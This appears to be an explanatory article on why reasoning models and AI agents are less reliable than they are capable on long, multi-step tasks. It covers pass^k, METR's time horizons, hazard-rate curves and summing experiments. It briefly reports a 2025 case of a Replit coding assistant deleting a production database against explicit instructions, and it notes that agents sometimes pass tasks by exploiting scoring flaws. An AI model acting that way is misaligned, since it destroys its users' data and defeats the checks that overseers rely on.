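# Reliability of reasoning models on multi-step tasks, and why it lags capability

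## What reliability means and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts), to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action with a tool such as a code editor or browser, reading the result, and picking the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Changing the scaffold can change the results, so an agent's published score describes the model and scaffold together.

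Reasoning models can solve very hard problems and still fail at ordinary ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. It also reports that models from several companies, shown a photograph of coffee mugs, failed to count the ones without steam. A model may also fail a task it solved an hour earlier, and failures become more common as tasks get longer. Researchers disagree about the cause and about whether the problem will go away as models improve.

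Capability is what a model can do on at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it does those things across repeated attempts and under small changes to the task or its surroundings. Reliability also depends on whether people can foresee the model's failures and how much harm those failures do. An agent that has fixed a difficult bug once in twenty tries has shown the capability, but whether to give it the next such bug depends on its reliability.

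*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) argues that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a weaker one can be highly reliable within the range of work it can handle. It criticizes most standard benchmarks for reporting only the share of tasks completed, which is the same whether an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks or on a different set each time.

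### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues set the randomness to zero for the models that allow it, but outcomes still differed between runs, which they attributed to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and server load. Researchers therefore repeat each task and summarise the results with two statistics. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

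The older of the two measures, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted it from Kulal and colleagues (2019) to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues explained that the second figure is the score when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of the 100 attempts. Pass@k therefore measures how often a user would get a correct solution if they could make k attempts and had a perfect checker.

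Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra built τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and an agent looks up and changes records under a written policy. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. A company that handles the same kind of refund thousands of times needs every one to come out right, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

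Both statistics need an estimate from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Then, for any k up to n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

To calculate pass@k and pass^k for a task, researchers consider every possible group of k attempts out of the n. pass@k is the fraction of groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the fraction with only successes. They then average each metric over tasks. Raising the observed success rate c/n to the power k overstates pass^k on average, because a rate measured from a few runs varies around the true one. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k, which Chen and colleagues warn against, tends to understate it.

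The difference is large when runs are few. Kelly and colleagues use n = 6 and k = 4. For a task with five successes in six runs, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, while the shortcut would give 48%. With six runs, the pass^4 of a single task can only be 0, 7, 33 or 100%, so the figure is meaningful only as an average over many tasks.

Chen and colleagues also published Codex's chance of solving each of three problems in one attempt: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Given a hundred attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the second at least once, and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third. But its chance of solving the first problem eight times in a row would be only 43%. The best randomness setting also depends on the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include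 a correct one. Tuning a system for pass@k may therefore make each single attempt less likely to succeed.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they solve each task. For example, Agent A might always solve the same seven of ten tasks and always fail the other three, while Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each of the ten on every attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
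|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass@8 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 70% | about 6% |

A is easier to deploy because its operator can learn where it fails. After a few trial runs, the operator can identify the three tasks A fails, give those to a person, and leave the other seven to A without checking them. With B, any of the ten results may be wrong on a given day, so someone has to check them all, which may take as much effort as doing the tasks.

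This assumes that people can recognise in advance the kind of task A will fail. If the three tasks it fails have nothing visible in common, A's record on ten familiar tasks is of little use for predicting whether it will complete an eleventh. B is also better wherever there is an easy and trustworthy way to check the results. The operator can complete all ten tasks by rerunning B until each result passes the check, which takes an average of 1.4 attempts per task. A would still complete only seven, however many times it was rerun.

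Real agents fall between the two. If GPT-4o had been like agent B, with a 61% chance of solving each retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but the measured figure was roughly ten times higher. GPT-4o must have solved a fair share of the tasks nearly every time, and the rest of its average must have come from tasks it solved only sometimes.

### METR's time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this method, which is used to estimate a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

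The method starts from a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original collection had about 170 tasks, and the version in use in early 2026 had about 230. Picking out the shell script among four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out the rules for converting one data format into another takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, which is near the long end of the range.

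METR gets these times by having skilled people, mostly outside contractors, do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples (for one hour and four hours, it is two hours). Where METR has no usable human time, its staff estimate one.

Agents then attempt every task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

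The last step is to fit a curve. For each model METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and the fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the observed passes and fails. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets the slope: the larger it is, the more sharply success drops off around h. Setting the probability to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

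horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon if β = 2 and a quarter of it if β = 1. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. If the formula held at that level, the model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

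METR (2026) explains, in a January note on the limits of the method, that the time horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can run by itself, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do everything a professional does in two hours. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and someone who knows the project would often be much quicker. The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers the next problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

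The time horizon is limited as a measure of reliability because it averages over tasks as well as attempts. An agent that always solves the same half of the two-hour tasks and never solves the rest would get the same horizon as an agent with an even chance on each. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the perfect records may be due to luck, because with six runs per task, an agent whose true success rate on a task is 90% will succeed on all six about half the time.

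The figures are also imprecise. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the selection of tasks alone often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. METR also found that occasional failures on very short tasks had inflated Claude Opus 4.6's headline figure, the 50% horizon. Such failures are nearly impossible under a logistic curve, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. One of the alternative curves in the note caps success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

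Human time is an imperfect scale for task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly changes how fast they grow.

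It has been hard to develop test tasks fast enough to keep up with improving models. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR warned on its measurements page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

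### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Repeated attempts and time horizons don't measure whether a failure was predictable or how much damage it did. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, which have long experience of certifying dependable machines. They found that these fields share four concerns (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

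Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. A coding agent is inconsistent if it repairs a function on Monday and breaks it on Tuesday, given identical files and instructions. Rabanser and colleagues look at the steps an agent takes as well as the result. An agent that sometimes backs up a database before changing its structure and sometimes afterwards may reach the same end state both times, but if it were interrupted halfway through, only the first order would leave a backup. They also track how much the cost varies from run to run.

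In the tests of 14 models that found reliability improving more slowly than accuracy, each agent attempted each task five times. The score for consistent outcomes divides the variance of the five results by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on that task, so that an agent does not lose marks merely for having a low success rate. With pass/fail results, a task earns credit if all five runs agree and none if they differ, so five failures count as perfectly consistent. Agent A from the earlier example would get full marks, even on the three tasks it always fails, while agent B's five runs would agree on only about 17% of tasks. A consistency score should therefore be reported with the success rate.

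Robustness is stable performance when conditions change a little. Suppose a coding agent can book a meeting through a calendar program's interface, and an update renames one field from "date" to "day". A robust agent reads the new description and still books the meeting. The metric is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues apply it to altered interfaces, faults such as a tool that times out, and paraphrased instructions, but not to deliberate attacks.

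Kelly and colleagues combine robustness and consistency in one strict measure. They write each problem in four closely related versions, run a model on every version, and estimate the chance that it would answer correctly on all sixteen of sixteen attempts, four per version. A model with an independent 98% chance of being correct on each attempt would get all sixteen right about 72% of the time.

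A system is predictable if its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. An agent that plans delivery routes and attaches a confidence to each plan has good calibration if about 80% of the plans it rates at 80% work. It has good discrimination if the plans that work get higher ratings than the plans that do not. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and rates every plan at 70% has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings don't help a dispatcher choose which plans to check. If agent B discriminated well enough that its wrong answers reliably came with low confidence, the operator could check those answers and accept the rest. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

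Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, to mean that failures do limited harm. They give the example of an AI coding assistant from the company Replit, which in July 2025 deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. A query that returns its rows in the wrong order is also a failure, but someone can fix it in a minute. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach, where a low-severity breach counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but report safety separately, so that an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time does not get a high score for behaving safely the other 99%.

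## The view that errors compound over long chains of steps

The simplest explanation for the gap between capability and reliability is that small error rates compound over many steps. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the agent finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish a hundred-step task 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps. On this view, a model can be excellent at every step of a long task and still usually fail the task.

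The best-known version of the argument is about tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, presented it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, he argued, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

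Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and sets out three assumptions behind it: errors are equally likely at every position, they are independent of each other, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The slides for a later seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula.

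The argument doesn't need the first two assumptions. The probability that every step succeeds is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. If none of these chances exceeds 1 − e, for some fixed e, their product over n steps can't exceed (1 − e)^n, even if error rates differ between steps or errors depend on one another. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains some, doesn't affect this calculation because the attempt has already failed at the first error.

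The argument depends on errors being unrecoverable. Miranda proposes an alternative model in which an agent is either on track or off track, and can get back on track after an error. Suppose that at each step an agent on track has a 1% chance of slipping, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of recovering. The chance that the agent is on track is then 91% after both 100 and 1,000 steps. Without recovery, the figures are 37% and practically zero. Recovery might come from the agent rereading its work, from a failed test, or from an outside procedure such as a vote among several attempts at each step. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test. It can't hold everywhere, since an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't get it back.

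The rate of fatal errors per token must be very low. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on chains of 24 arithmetic steps. The model wrote about 3,500 tokens per chain in one experiment, and in another it got all 24 steps right in 87% of runs. If one token in a thousand were fatal, only about 3% of answers that long would be correct. Either fatal tokens are much rarer than that, or the model corrects most slips as it writes. LeCun's formula could still hold with a tiny e, but failure would then be likely only in answers far longer than these.

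The argument is stronger for agents, because they change files and databases, and an early mistake can spoil hours of later work.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

METR's time-horizon data let researchers check whether agents' success rates fall with task length as the argument predicts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) analyzed the data using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute of human working time a task requires, the agent has the same chance of failing, given no failure so far.

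The formula follows from p^n. Divide a task of t minutes into short intervals of length d, and suppose the agent fails in each with probability r × d. It survives all t/d of them with probability (1 − rd)^(t/d), which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals shrink. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so an agent that follows it has a half-life h, equal to ln 2 / r, and

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

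The half-life is METR's 50% horizon. Setting the probability to p and solving for t gives the other horizons:

horizon at success rate p = h × log₂(1/p)

For an agent with a half-life of h, the 80% horizon is then 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon about 0.0145h. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a half-life of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of under two minutes.

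Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, Ord calculated, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, the 99% horizon about four years after, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after.

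Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He argued that any model other than a constant hazard has to assume some systematic change in the hazard, and he did not think the data warranted that. He did not claim that the hazard was exactly constant.

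Ord judged that exponential curves fit METR's results for six agents about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He ran no formal comparison and said that one was needed. He also checked the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which would be 0.32 under an exponential curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, it was 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error.

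That ratio is sensitive to how METR fits its curves. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for the same model from that month as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Ord's prediction lies between the two estimates, so this check neither confirms nor refutes the half-life.

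Human performance did not fit a constant hazard. The humans in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at repairing failed subtasks. He also suggested that the result might come from pooling people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would fail early and the pooled curve would flatten.

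### A hazard that falls with task length

The formal comparison came in January 2026 from Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in survival analysis:

probability of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve along the time axis. It is the task length at which success has fallen to 37%. The shape k determines how the hazard changes with time, because the hazard at time t is

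hazard = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

When k = 1, the time term drops out, leaving Ord's constant hazard. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as with a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the exponent is negative and the hazard falls, so an agent that has not yet failed is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first. With k = 0.6, the hazard at the sixtieth minute is about a fifth of the hazard at the first.

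In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord conceded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k, the extra parameter in the more flexible curve, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. The values of k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved over the years. Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. For humans, k was about 0.37.

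Progress had therefore come from the scale and not the shape. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point, but this hazard fell with length in much the same way. METR found something similar when it tested eleven ways of modeling the success curve by how well each predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that the differences in slope between models were mostly noise.

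For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter k means a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. If the horizon is one hour, the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 0.4% with a constant hazard (k = 1), 9% with k = 0.6, and 22% with k = 0.37, the human value. On a one-minute task, the chances are 99%, 94% and 86%. Skilled professionals surely do better than 86% on one-minute tasks, so there is little reason to trust the curves far from the 50% horizon.

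The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, which Ord reports was slightly ahead, and the two also performed similarly in METR's own tests on held-out tasks. Both imply a falling hazard, so neither supports the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes. With a slope β of 1, for example, the logistic curve has a hazard of 1/(h + t), which halves between the start of a task and the 50% horizon. The choice between the two curves matters most for predictions of very high reliability.

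### Why the 99% horizon is nearly unknown

All the curves in this table have a 50% horizon of exactly one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |
| Weibull, k = 0.8 | 15 minutes | 18 seconds | 3% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |

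The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with k = 0.8 agree at 50% and 80%, the two levels that METR publishes, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. Across the table, the 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 17. In the comparison Ord cites, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Ord slightly favoured the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. But he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

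Settling the question would take data from many very short tasks, because the curves hardly differ in the middle of the range. But occasional failures on very short tasks already distort the logistic fit, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. The fitting procedure scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the score ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%.

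METR's note of March 2026 compared different ways of drawing the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable ones, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. Some of the alternatives had thicker tails, which allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and two imposed a ceiling on success. A ceiling can rule out horizons at high success rates. If a model fails one trivial task in 50, however short, its success rate never exceeds 98%, so it has no 99% horizon.

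Uncertain task lengths also make reliability on short tasks hard to measure. METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where staff estimated the length instead, the factor was four. Some tasks labelled as short are therefore long, and failures on them look like errors on easy tasks. The suite also has only 66 single-step tasks lasting a few seconds, so one broken task would keep every model below 99% on that group.

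Such failures also affect the shape of the Weibull curve. A model that misreads one instruction in 50, or is given a few faulty tasks, will fail some tasks of every length, including the shortest. The fitted curve will therefore have a high hazard in the first seconds and a lower one later, which pushes the shape parameter k below 1 even if the model's work does not improve as it goes along.

### Recovery, or a mix of easy and hard tasks?

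The falling hazard in METR's data does not by itself show that agents become more reliable once they get through the difficult opening of a task. METR records only whether each task ended in success, so the later hours on the curve come from other, longer tasks.

A mix of tasks can produce the same curve without any recovery. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the hazard is constant within each group. The pooled success rate is 45% for one-hour tasks, 36% for two-hour tasks and 30% for three-hour tasks. That is a relative drop of 55% over the first hour, 21% over the second and 16% over the third. The hazard seems to fall steeply only because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, noting that the hazard might be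 constant for every task without appearing constant in the aggregate.

Tasks of equal length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data compared each agent's repeated runs on each task. If task length alone determined an agent's chance of success, the runs should have all succeeded or all failed for about 60% of agent-task pairs, but this happened for 83%. An agent mostly either can or can't do a given task, and the task's length only roughly predicts which.

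Zhao proved that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from a suitable mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, as could METR's logistic curve when β is 1 or less. If the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, the fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within individual tasks. A fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises while the agent works.

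Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult task of double the length, because the total exposure to failure is the same. The horizon for two successes out of two should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, whatever the mix of tasks. It will be more than half if the hazard rises as the agent works, because lengthening a task then lowers the chance of success more than repeating it does, and less than half if the hazard falls.

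When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model in the main analyses showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the typical model in the newer release, the two-success horizon was about 63% of the ordinary one, which points to a rising hazard. Ten models in that release had 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the results for nine of them excluded a constant or falling hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, the results excluded it for none of them. These findings remove the main support for the view that models recover within a task, but they are at most suggestive evidence against it.

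The repeated-run test has its own weakness, which is that it assumes the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a half-hour task. Zhao checked this assumption on the arithmetic chains. Each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another, so the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain can be identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task and in 72% when the task continued to step 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right less often in 96-step chains than in 48-step chains, by 31 percentage points.

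The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the rise in error rate on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b. The lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, so an overfull context can't be the reason. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, the error rate returned to its level on short chains.

These were small models working without tools on one artificial task, but the result undermines the usual use of p^n, which is to measure p on short tasks and raise it to a power. Squaring Qwen3-8B's 24-step success rate predicts that about three runs in four would get all 48 steps right, but when Zhao repeated the experiment, few runs reached the last six steps without an error. Errors accumulated faster than the formula predicts because each step became less reliable inside a longer task.

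### Counting steps instead of human minutes

Human time may also be the wrong thing to count. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks for *Beyond pass@1*, with 33 for each combination of three kinds of work and four ranges of human time. Ten open models attempted every task three times under each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. Each task had three to six weighted subtasks, so agents could earn partial credit. The table gives average scores under the simpler scaffold, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting.

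| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, scores in software fell by half, while scores on documents barely moved. Khanal and colleagues point to the number of actions. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends that time reading, which a model does quickly. A software task that takes a person equally long needs 15 to 25. The flat document scores are therefore compatible with p^n if n counts the agent's actions, but they are a serious objection to measuring the hazard per minute of human time. Length is also not the only source of failure, since agents lost about a quarter of the credit on even the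 shortest document tasks.

The full-completion rate, averaged over all three kinds of work, fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, then 51%, and levelled off at 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability decays faster than it would if errors were independent. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. They treat a long task as four short ones in a row, so independent errors would give a 33% completion rate on long tasks, but the model completed 22%.

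Their full results don't support this. Eight of the ten models completed more of the long tasks than the same fourth-power rule predicts. DeepSeek V3, for instance, should have dropped from 93% to about 75% but completed 85%. On medium tasks, however, counted as two short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The multipliers are also guesses. Tasks of 30 to 120 minutes are at least six times as long as tasks of up to five minutes, and with an exponent of six or more, the predictions would fall further below what the models achieved. The study does establish that the decline varies widely between models. The three strongest still completed about 80% of the longest tasks, and the two weakest completed 8%.

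The test conditions probably exaggerated the effect of task length. The harness stopped an agent after a fixed number of steps or 120,000 tokens of input, and such limits cut off long tasks more often than short ones. The study is also weaker evidence about reasoning models than about language models in general, because it included no proprietary models and Khanal and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for the two Qwen3 models.

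Khanal and colleagues recorded where some of the attempts broke down. For GLM-4.5 Air, one of the stronger models, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3 it rose from 2% to 11%. They see this as a sign that agents persist in an early mistake instead of recovering from it. It also fits Zhao's finding that the opening steps of a long task are harder than the same steps in a short one. The first subtask of a long project may also be bigger. Either way, these agents failed before they had built up a long chain of completed work.

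## The view that small gains per step buy much longer tasks

The formula p^n also supports optimism. If small errors compound over a long task, so do small improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They ask how many steps, H, a model can take before its chance of a flawless record falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

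H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Starting from 99% accuracy, three halvings raise it to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. On a benchmark of one-step questions, these gains of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points would look like stagnation, even though the 50% horizon grew eightfold. Unreliability on tasks of any given length may therefore be temporary, but high reliability comes much later, as the last column of the table shows.

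Small gains can also require a lot of compute. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) at MIT estimate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, although better training methods can replace part of that increase. They add that the value of the gain depends on the user. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours benefits less and less as success within each interval approaches 100%, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible task keeps benefiting.

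Sinha and colleagues assumed constant accuracy and no recovery only for illustration, and then tested whether accuracy really stays constant.

### Execution without planning

A model that fails a long task may have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that isolates the slips by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt provides the knowledge in a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user sends one or more of these words, which serve as the plan. The model looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total.

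In the first experiment, open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families received one word per turn and had to answer at once, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

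Models made almost no errors when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers, even over many turns. They slowly became less accurate when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

Models could process many more words in a single turn when they reasoned in writing. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could process in one turn while still giving the correct total at least 80% of the time. None of the models they tested got past six words when answering directly, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have at least hundreds of billions of parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, handled over 100, and the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 handled more. The last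 column of this table applies the formula to their results, assuming equal and independent steps.

| Model | Words summed in one turn | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini's. This is the clearest support for the claim that short benchmarks can hide large differences. The counts are rough because Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 trials per frontier model.

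A neural network could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which theorists generally believe require sequential work. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they multiplied much longer chains with it.

### Errors planted in the history

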